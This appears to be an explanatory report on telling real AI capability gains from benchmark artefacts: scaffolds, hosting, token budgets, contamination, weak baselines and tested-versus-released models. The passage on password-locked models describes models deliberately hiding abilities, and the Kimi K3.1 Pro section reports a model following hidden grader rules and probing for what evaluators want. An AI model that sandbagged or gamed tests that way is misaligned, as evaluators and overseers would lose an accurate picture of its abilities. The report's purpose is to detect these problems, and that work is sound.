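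METR has since added tasks that call for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its November 2026 update, covers public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that METR staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them to be useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are currently weaker at such work, but it would take repeated tests over time to show that they are also improving at it more slowly.

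Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real research tasks AI completed inside OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This fits the idea that developers have trained models for tidy, checkable tasks. But the period is short, and staff may have given the models messier work as the models improved.

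### Could the benchmarks have bent the line?

Epoch's three accelerating measures may share a fault, which would mean they don't confirm the acceleration independently. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 22 came out in April 2024 or later, so the tests changed at about the same time as the trend. Many of the new ones involve code, mathematics or long sequences of steps. If models began improving faster at reasoning but not at other skills, an index that shifted towards reasoning tests would bend upwards, while one with a fixed mix of skills might not.

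The mathematics index similarly joins a test from 2021 to harder ones that appeared from late 2024 onwards. METR's tasks range from single actions that take seconds to projects with many steps. As with the ten-part answers in the previous section, a modest improvement on each step can greatly raise the success rate on a whole task. As models moved from short tasks to long ones, their horizons could have started to grow faster even if their success on each step kept improving at the old rate. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark throughout, so under this measurement explanation it should show no break, and Epoch found none. Its straight line therefore supports the measurement explanation about as well as it supports targeted training.

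The formula already gives each benchmark its own slope, so steeper new tests should not bend the index by themselves. The bend would require either a change in the mix of skills or score curves that depart from the assumed shape. Ho and colleagues found that another shape, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, fitted about equally well. They also dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, and the yearly rate mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units. But neither check shows whether the 2024 break would still appear. Testing that would require refitting the trend on one fixed set of tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for any of the models, old or new, and few such tests exist.

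A better reply is that a shift towards reasoning tests bends the index only if models really are improving faster at reasoning than at other things. The objection then undermines the claim that AI capability in general accelerated, but not the narrower claim that developers changed something that made models better at reasoning. An outsider looking for an undisclosed change mainly needs the narrower claim. This reply doesn't work against the argument about multi-step tasks, because there the bend could appear even if models kept improving at the same rate.

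### How Anthropic explained its own bend

Developers can infer more from a break because they know what they changed. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch index. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its record-setting models, with a break between them, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It repeated this with the break placed at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

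The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. That range is wide partly because the later line is fitted to very few models. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and it found the index sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. For each model it used the highest-scoring combination of thinking mode and effort level, so extra inference compute could have contributed to the bend.

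Anthropic wrote that the slope "does not, on its own, tell us why". It wanted to know whether AI assistance had doubled the pace of its research, and it gave four reasons for thinking not:

- Staff involved in the advances that it could identify said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI.
- Any acceleration up to Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, so the bend could not show what Mythos Preview itself contributed to research.
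- Technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, because research also needs computing power.
- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions shrank when Anthropic followed them up.

Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive. The productivity figure is also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what Anthropic means by the figure and how far the company endorses it. Outsiders learned that human researchers had found a significant advance, but not what it was.

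In September, Anthropic applied the same method to Claude Mythos 5.1. The model scored 161.98 on the company's index, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.20 to 169.00. This was above the historical trend line but roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview. Anthropic saw no further acceleration and no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

METR then examined the company's internal data from August to October and reached a different conclusion about the more recent period. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that progress on Anthropic's index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that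 METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

The two attributions can both be right, since Anthropic's April analysis covered only the work that led up to Mythos Preview. METR also had scores for three internal models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public models alone fit a single step up at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise, but that this reading fails once the internal models are included. An outsider with a perfect index of every released model could therefore have mistaken a lasting acceleration for a one-off jump. Outsiders also cannot check METR's explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

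## Could a different test setup or more computation explain the gain?

Outsiders who can run the models can measure how much of a jump came from the setup by testing both models in both setups, as in the earlier hypothetical jump from 50% to 65%. In this crossover design, the setup includes everything around the weights, such as the scaffold, the hosting company and the token budget.

### Running both models in both setups

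In that earlier case, the effects of the model and the scaffold overlapped, but they can also reinforce each other. Suppose a developer's old model scored 40% in an old scaffold, and its new model scores 70% in a new one. An evaluator runs the two missing combinations and gets these results:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% |
| New model | 50% | 70% |

The new scaffold adds 12 points to the old model's score and 20 to the new model's. The new model adds 10 points in the old scaffold and 18 in the new one. If the two effects simply added up, the final score would be 40 + 12 + 10, or 62%. The actual score is 70%, and the extra 8 points are the interaction, which appears only when the new model runs in the new scaffold.

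The scaffold therefore accounts for either 12 or 20 of the 30 points, depending on the order, and neither order is more correct. A common convention is to average the two, which gives 16 points to the scaffold and 14 to the model. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It splits the interaction in half, so the ranges are worth reporting too. A third factor, such as the token budget, would raise the number of combinations from four to eight and the number of orders from two to six.

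A positive interaction, as here, might mean that the developer trained the new model to use tools that only the new scaffold offers. A negative one suggests that the scaffold makes up for a weakness that the new model no longer has. But the interaction is hard to measure because it combines the noise in all four scores. On a 500-question test, its standard error would be about 4.4 points if the four scores were independent samples, so an interaction of 8 points would not be statistically significant. A paired comparison would reduce the noise.

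CAIS checked its own setup with a crossover on SWE-Bench Pro. It normally tests every model in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, and it reran three OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. GPT-5.4's score rose from 50.5% to 54.7%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 nano's rose from 37.4% to 52.1%. Comparing nano in Terminus-2 with GPT-5.4 in Codex would give a gap of 17.3 points, but the gap between the two models is 13.1 points when both run in Terminus-2 and only 2.6 when both run in Codex. The interaction is strongly negative, meaning that changing both the model and the scaffold adds much less than the sum of the gains from changing each alone.

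### How far the setup can move a score

Epoch AI compared only three scaffolds when it found differences of up to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified. The range grows when many teams build their own. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audited public SWE-bench results and found Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine scaffolds, where it solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 points. Some teams probably worked harder than others or tuned their scaffolds to a particular model, so scaffold design may not explain the whole range. Scores can also vary widely under the same scaffold name. Three submissions that paired the same named scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on different dates solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

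Subtracting a standard allowance for each scaffold doesn't work, because a scaffold's effect depends on the model. Liu and colleagues tested nine sets of two models and two scaffolds, and six showed a significant interaction between model and scaffold after correction for multiple comparisons. In one set, the scaffold that did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with GPT-4o. An allowance may not carry over between benchmarks either. On safety tests, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) attributes 0.5% of the variation in outcomes to the scaffold's average effect, and about three times as much to its interaction with the choice of benchmark.

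Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) avoided the problem of uneven effort with a controlled experiment in *MedicalHarness*. They ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The rest came from the model and from differences between repeated runs. In an extreme case, on finding facts in long patient histories, Gemma4-26B scored 49% in one scaffold and 77% in another.

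Changing the scaffold usually affected how often the model gave an answer more than how well it did on the questions it answered under each scaffold. An evaluator with logs can therefore count blank and unfinished answers. If the old model left many blanks in the old setup and few in the new one, the new setup probably let it finish work it could already do.

A scaffold can also leak answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a report about tau-bench, which tests agents on handling customer requests. According to the report, the benchmark's official few-shot scaffold shows the model worked examples, some of which overlapped with the test itself. A gain from that scaffold would look like the result of better prompting.

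Hosting can matter even more than the scaffold. When Epoch AI ran the open model GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond through 15 services, it scored around 80% on the best and below 40% on the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Much of the spread came from hosts that refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty answers or cut answers off below their advertised token limit. Epoch normally clears such errors before reporting results, but in this experiment it retried each failed question up to three times and then marked it wrong, so the spread shows what a careless evaluator might get.

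Epoch also found that hosts served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3, and it notes that hosts tend to fix launch bugs over time. A score from launch week can therefore be too low, and a rerun a month later can be much higher even though the weights are the same. The interface also affects scores. MiniMax, a model developer, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own API and the standard interface that most evaluators use.

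Evaluators sometimes change several parts of a setup at once. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits for that benchmark on 12 February 2026, and scores rose significantly. Epoch reran key models, and its main chart now shows only results from the new version. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't show which of the three changes raised the scores.

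Published results rarely contain a full crossover of models and test setups, so an outsider usually has to pay for the missing runs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that most scaffolds in its data appeared on only one benchmark, which makes their effects hard to estimate. On SWE-bench Verified, only 61 of the 134 submissions that Liu and colleagues examined had a single usable model label.

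### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published one model's results on ARC-AGI-3 in two test setups. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for managing context, the text that a model can see at one time. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, which summarises the older parts of a long conversation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

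| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC Prize's two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The harness alone added 35.9 points at max effort and 45.1 at high effort. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so a difference as small as that between 98.6% and 99.9% may be noise.

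More computation doesn't explain the gap. At max effort, the better run cost less, at $17,332 compared with $26,098. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter across the combinations of game and effort level that it solved in both harnesses.

OpenAI had described the likely cause in July, when it investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

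Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, 54.9 points above Sol's official score of 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score also came from the Standard harness. Many people instead compared it with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. TNW acknowledged in the same article that its own launch coverage had made this comparison.

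ARC Prize's published results cover both models in both test setups, except for Sol with the adapter on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores. Results on the public games allow a rough estimate of that missing score. OpenAI's settings tripled Sol's score on the public games, adding 25 points. If the adapter also tripled Sol's official score, Sol would reach about 22%. If it added 25 points instead, Sol would reach about 33%. At max effort, with both models using the adapter, Astra would then lead Sol by 66 to 76 points, compared with 55 points in the Standard harness. On either assumption, the new model accounts for most of the 91-point rise from Sol in the Standard harness to Astra with the adapter, whether the model or the setup is changed first.

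ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness to use. ARC Prize argues that a common interface allows a fair comparison between developers, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains and deploys its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so the official harness tests them in unfamiliar conditions. Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different uses of the score. For explaining a jump, it matters more that both models ran in the same harness.

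The same harness can suit some models better than others. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised the official ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8% to 30.2%. Both scores came from the official setup, so the gain appears to come from the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If it had, part of the difference between Sol and Opus 5 came from the API. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said that general settings available to every API user were acceptable, but harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format were not.

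His distinction matters because a custom harness can contain its builders' insight. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a handmade harness on a game the harness's builders knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. An outsider who suspects that a scaffold supplies the reasoning credited to a model can run the same test with tasks the scaffold's builders have never seen.

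### Comparing models at equal budgets

A developer can also raise a score by letting a model compute for longer or try more often. If a model solves a task in 40% of independent attempts, at least one of three attempts will succeed 78% of the time. A developer that counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds can therefore nearly double the model's score without changing its weights.

To measure how much computation contributes to a score, an evaluator runs the model at several token budgets and plots its score against the tokens used. More computation moves the model along this curve, while better weights usually shift the curve so that the model scores higher with the same budget.

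Suppose an old model scores 40% with 10,000 tokens per task and 54% with 40,000. Its developer publishes the 40% score, then announces a successor that scores 58%, an apparent gain of 18 points. If the successor used 40,000 tokens per task, 14 of those points come from the larger budget and the gain at equal budgets is only 4 points.

A larger budget of the same kind also can't explain the jump if the old model's curve has levelled off well below the new score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* reports that scores typically level off as thinking time increases. If the developer has only raised a limit, a quicker check is to see in the logs how often the old model reached the lower one. If it seldom did, the higher limit makes little difference. Epoch AI, for example, allows two million uncached tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and has seen models reach its limits only in unusual cases,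 such as when they get stuck in a loop.

Curves of score against cost can also show progress that scores alone don't. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, compares results on ARC-AGI-1, an older test made of visual puzzles. An early version of OpenAI's o3 reached 75% at $200 per task and 88% at more than $1,000. About a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% at 49 cents per task, about 400 times less than o3 had cost for the same score.

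When models are compared at equal budgets, the result depends on the unit. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53, on an index that combines several tests. Argon used 62,000 output tokens per task and Astra used 27,000, but at Google's launch discount Argon cost $1.99 per task and Astra cost $3.26. A limit in tokens would therefore favour Astra, while a limit in dollars would favour Argon until the discount ends and Argon's cost rises to $3.98. Tokens are usually the better unit for explaining a jump in scores, because a developer can change its prices without changing the model. But they are still an imperfect measure, since a larger model does more computation per token.

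Effort labels are a poor substitute for measuring how much computation a model used. In the Standard harness, running Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $49,791 with reasoning off and $26,098 at max effort, perhaps because a model that thinks more wastes fewer moves. The effect of effort on the score also depends on the harness. Going from low to max effort added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point with the adapter, where Astra was already near the maximum score. An evaluator who varied effort only with the adapter would wrongly conclude that thinking time hardly matters on these games.

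### When the tested model is not the released one

A crossover assumes that outsiders can run the same model that earned the published score. Two cases from 2025 show how this assumption can fail.

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, about four months before releasing it. It said that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath with aggressive use of computation during the test, while earlier models had stayed below 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released o3 and got about 10%. As an outsider, Epoch could only suggest possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computation, or the test problems might have differed, since the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290.

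ARC Prize had also tested the December version, which got the 75% and 88% scores on ARC-AGI-1. The released o3 scored 53% at medium effort. The lower score suggested that the model had changed, and ARC Prize then reported that OpenAI had confirmed this. The released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and all its compute settings were smaller than those of the version ARC Prize had tested. This confirms that both the weights and the computation changed, but not how much each contributed to the drop on FrontierMath.

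Meta's case involved LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put the model in second place. Users soon noticed that the model they could download wrote quite differently from the one on the site, and inferred that Meta had submitted another version. Meta had called the tested model an experimental chat version in its announcement, and had added in a note that it was optimised for conversation. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and later added the released version, which ranked around 32nd.

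Meta denied the separate accusation that it had trained the models on test sets. It said that hosting services still adjusting their software to the new models had caused some of the poor results users reported. This was plausible, given how much Epoch's results for GLM-4.6 varied by host, but it could not explain why Meta had submitted a different version to LMArena. TNW reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the company had fudged the Llama 4 results.

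*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes another advantage for Meta. LMArena let some developers test several private versions and withdraw scores they didn't want to publish. According to the paper, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. This can cause the same bias as reporting the best of many runs. In the paper's experiment, even two identical copies of one model received different ratings, and the gap was wider when the versions differed.

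In both cases, outsiders had good evidence that the published score didn't describe the released model. They could measure the gap by rerunning the model, but they needed the developer or the test's operator to tell them what had changed. A rerun can also score lower for an innocent reason, such as a faulty host, so an evaluator should first check that the setup reproduces another model's known score.

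### Baselines that are too low

The old model's score can also cause a false jump. If an evaluator ran the old model badly and the new one well, the new model will appear better even if the two are equally capable. Researchers call the old score an under-elicited baseline because the test failed to draw out what the model could do.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. If OpenAI had released the same weights under a new name and published only the higher score, the renamed model would have seemed almost three times as good.

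Developers choose how to run their own models and often which baselines to report. According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that several scores had changed after publication. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%, with the higher score coming from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had fallen from 87.8% to 78% and then risen to 83%. Changes like these can shrink or widen a new model's lead by several points even when its own score stays the same. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the checkpoint, scaffold and run.

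Evaluators can't easily tell how much ability a test has missed, because nobody knows the model's true ability. Researchers have therefore hidden known abilities on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the models look weak, although their weights contain the abilities. The researchers then tried to recover these abilities without the password, as an evaluator would.

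Fine-tuning on a small number of high-quality demonstrations was often enough to bring out the skill, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow field. Reinforcement learning also often worked when researchers could judge the model's answers but had no demonstrations, though somewhat less reliably. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model the whole skill, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly unlocked an ability the model already had.

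Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made the ability harder to recover by building some of their models with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing unless the password is present. Better prompts could still bring out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. An evaluator who had tried only prompts would have concluded that the model could not write the code.

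The comparison with real baselines is loose because a deliberately locked model may behave differently from one run in a poor harness. The experiments still show that a small training change can produce a large jump by making an existing ability easier to reach. This counts as a change to the weights, but it is very different from months of new training.

An outsider can check whether the old model already had the ability if its weights are public or its developer sells fine-tuning. The evaluator fine-tunes the old model on a few good demonstrations, gives it the new model's scaffold and token budget, and retests it on different problems. If the old model catches up, most of the jump came from better access to an ability it already had. If it doesn't, the new model has probably gained something, although the evaluator may have failed to find the right way to bring out the old model's ability.

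## Had the model seen the test?

Contamination is harder to check than the test setup, because rerunning the benchmark doesn't reveal it. An outsider has to compare the model's score on the benchmark with its score on questions it can't have seen, or look for traces of the benchmark in the model's output.

### Comparing familiar questions with new ones

The simplest comparison is between a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The model can have seen only the earlier questions. The null hypothesis (the assumption that the comparison could reject) is that the model does equally well on both groups if they are equally difficult.

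Suppose a model solves 60% of 200 programming problems from the year before its cutoff and 45% of 200 problems from the year after. The gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The method's main weakness is that the later problems may simply be harder. An evaluator can check this by testing a second model whose cutoff comes after all 400 problems. If the second model's score doesn't drop, the two sets are probably about equally hard, and the first model's drop is more likely due to its cutoff than to the difficulty of the problems.

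Roberts and colleagues applied the method to problems from two programming sites, Codeforces and Project Euler, and checked how often each problem appeared on GitHub. GPT models did better on problems that appeared more often, but only among problems from before the cutoff. Rising difficulty alone would not easily produce that pattern.

Cutoffs also matter for score jumps because a new model usually has a later cutoff than its predecessor. If a benchmark came out between the two cutoffs, the old model hadn't seen it in training, but the new model may have. Developers don't always disclose the cutoff, and fine-tuning may add material from after it.

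A second approach is to write new questions that closely resemble the old ones. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a widely used test of grade-school mathematics, and called the new set GSM1k. The null hypothesis is that a model scores the same on both tests. Some models did clearly worse on GSM1k, while many of the strongest did about as well on both.

The comparison only works if the two sets are equally difficult, so Zhang and colleagues matched them on features such as how often people solved the problems and how many steps the solutions took. Even with a perfect match, a drop in score could mean either that the model had seen the original questions or that its developer had trained it so narrowly on that style of question that small differences cause it to fail. MaxxBench, which alters existing coding tasks, leaves the same ambiguity. A model that does equally well on both sets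 may still have seen the original questions but been able to solve them anyway.

### Looking for traces of the test

Oren and colleagues proposed a test that needs no new questions. A benchmark's published file usually lists its questions in an arbitrary order. A model that trained on the file may assign that order a higher probability than other orders of the same questions, but there is no reason to expect this from a model that never saw the file.

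The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to the questions in their published order, then shuffles them m times and measures each shuffled version. If k of the shuffles are at least as probable as the published order, the p-value is:

p = (k + 1)/(m + 1)

If the published order is more probable under the model than any of 999 shuffles, p is 1 in 1,000. This result is unusually clean because the null hypothesis gives the exact probability of such a ranking. The test fails if the published order isn't arbitrary, for example if the file runs from easy to hard.

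The test's main weakness is that it detects only one kind of exposure. A model trained on the questions in a different order, or scattered across many web pages, could pass it easily. The evaluator also needs the probability of each token, which many commercial APIs don't provide.

The fourth kind of test looks for benchmark questions in the model's output. Its null hypothesis is that a model would not write out a test question word for word if it had never seen it. Earlier versions often gave the model the first half of a question and asked for the rest, but the first half can make much of the second easy to guess. A stricter version counts only questions that are entirely absent from the prompt.

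A long matching passage is strong evidence that the model saw the test, since such matches rarely happen by accident. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because a model can benefit from text that it can't recite, or can recite only with a different prompt.

### What four base models recited

In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues ran the stricter test on four public base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. Base models have been through pretraining but not post-training (the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). Each prompt contained a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark. The researchers switched off the signals that normally end an answer, so the model kept writing after it had answered. They then compared the extra text with the rest of the benchmark.

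A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. Differences in capitals and spacing didn't matter, but a paraphrase didn't count. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just write another program that worked.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval under this rule, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. In one case, ERNIE answered problem 66 and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, including the original's misspelling "examble". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced problem 67 with the same misspelling.

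Qin and colleagues also recalculated each model's scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

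ERNIE fell from first place to last, losing 16.6 points. About 12.7 of those points came from the benchmarks HumanEval, GSM8K and OpenBookQA (a multiple-choice test of basic science).

Some of the matches are not evidence of exposure. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. The four models each reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of it. The paper warns against reading these matches as leaks, but the recalculated averages still include them as wrong answers. They account for about a third of DeepSeek's small drop in average score.

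The results don't show how the questions got into the training data. People have copied HumanEval across the web since 2021, and even the two models with few leaks reproduced some of it. Baidu may have included the test deliberately or failed to filter it out.

### Why the recalculated score is a floor

The figure of 68.55 is not an estimate of ERNIE's ability, because marking a leaked question wrong assumes that the model would have failed it without exposure, which is often false. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score falls from 100% to 3.66% because it can get credit for only six problems. A model this strong on other tests would surely solve more than six short programming problems without having seen them.

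The recalculated score is therefore a lower bound on what the model would have scored without exposure if the matching rule caught every leak, which it probably didn't. ERNIE's average fell to 62.94 when Qin and colleagues dropped the requirement to reproduce the answer, and to 60.93 when they required only the question itself.

HumanEval+ shows how much the strict rule can miss. It uses the same problems as HumanEval but checks solutions more thoroughly and can have different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of HumanEval+'s questions, but it reproduced both the question and HumanEval+'s own solution in only 6.1% of cases. Under the strict rule, ERNIE therefore gets 78.66% on HumanEval+ and 3.66% on HumanEval, although it had evidently seen nearly all the problems in both.

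The published percentages also allow a more informative comparison, between ERNIE's accuracy on the questions that it reproduced and its accuracy on the rest:

| Benchmark | Share reproduced | Accuracy on reproduced questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 76% | 50% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 92% | 86–87% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 99% | 97% |

On GPQA-Main, a larger set of science questions related to GPQA-Diamond, the gap is too large to be chance. ERNIE scored 50% on the rest, close to the other three models' scores of 48% to 51% on the full test. Its own score on the full test was 59%, so exposure may explain most or all of its lead there.

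On GSM8K and OpenBookQA, the gap is small. This may mean that ERNIE would have done nearly as well without exposure. It may also mean that ERNIE had seen the remaining questions but didn't recite them, which is plausible given that it recited more than 80% of each test. Testing ERNIE on new problems like those in GSM1k could help show which explanation is right for GSM8K, because its score should fall sharply if it depends on recall.

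### Hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Exposure can also show up in how an agent works on a task. In Terminal-Bench, an agent receives instructions, and a test it can't see then checks its work. But the benchmark's dataset is hosted online, so a training set could include it.

Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker examined this question in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, a report that R40 Research released on 3 November 2026 without peer review. According to Qin and colleagues, Schaeffer and Räuker found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro treated rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0 as its own instructions in 23.3% of attempts, while the earlier Kimi K3 never did. When a task file was edited to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

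Qin and colleagues then repeated the search on 63 tasks, with one attempt per task. An automatic judge looked for hidden rules that appeared in the model's reasoning but not in the instructions or in anything the model had read during the task. It found candidates on 9 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 for K3. If the two models were equally prone to this, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 1 to 2% of the time. The researchers also wrote the start of each model's reasoning to prompt it to list its instructions. This produced candidates on 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 for K3.

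These counts may include good guesses. In one task, the model had to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, and it listed the exact range of notes that the hidden test allowed for each of the four voices. The instructions gave no ranges, but music textbooks do, so a model could produce similar ones from general knowledge.

The Kimi models may be especially inclined to guess hidden rules. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the earlier model, K3, constantly mentioned a "grader" in biology tasks, even when there wasn't one, and spent many tokens trying to infer what the evaluation's writer wanted. If K3.1 Pro had become better at such inferences, it would state more hidden rules without having seen them.

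Guessing explains other cases less well. In a food science task, K3.1 Pro had a physical reason to add a correction to its calculation, but decided against it because it wrongly believed that its instructions prohibited it. The resulting answer of 5.703 fell within the range that the hidden test accepted. The edited task file is stronger evidence against guessing, because a model that was only guessing what the test would accept should have changed its guess when the file contradicted it.

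Exposure still doesn't explain the whole of K3.1 Pro's score. If the model passed all 9 flagged tasks only because it knew a hidden rule, exposure added about 14 percentage points to its score on the 63 tasks. The effect could be smaller, because the model might have passed some of those tasks anyway, or larger, because it could use a rule without mentioning it.

A leaderboard that rates models on real users' sessions also provides independent evidence that K3.1 Pro improved. K3.1 Pro rated 5.1% above the average model, up from 0.9% for K3, and ran terminal commands more reliably, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Having seen a leaked benchmark would not directly help a model with users' own tasks.

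In the same report, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%, but only 38.1% on the related Terminal-Bench-Science, where Astra scored 68.1%. This pattern is weak evidence by itself that K3.1 Pro had been exposed to Terminal-Bench 4.0, because Claude Fable 5.1 has a similar profile, with 57.9% and 40.0%.

### Did the exposure happen in post-training?

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which came out before the R40 report, describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3". It attributes the improvement to much more computation for post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. If the hidden tests had been in K3's pretraining data, both models would have been trained on them. Since K3 hardly ever stated the rules, K3.1 Pro probably encountered them after pretraining.

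This argument could be wrong because K3 may have learned the rules without readily expressing them. Post-training may then have brought them out, as fine-tuning brought out the hidden skills of password-locked models. K3's 6 candidates out of 66 when asked to list its instructions are consistent with this, but they could also be guesses or errors by the judge.

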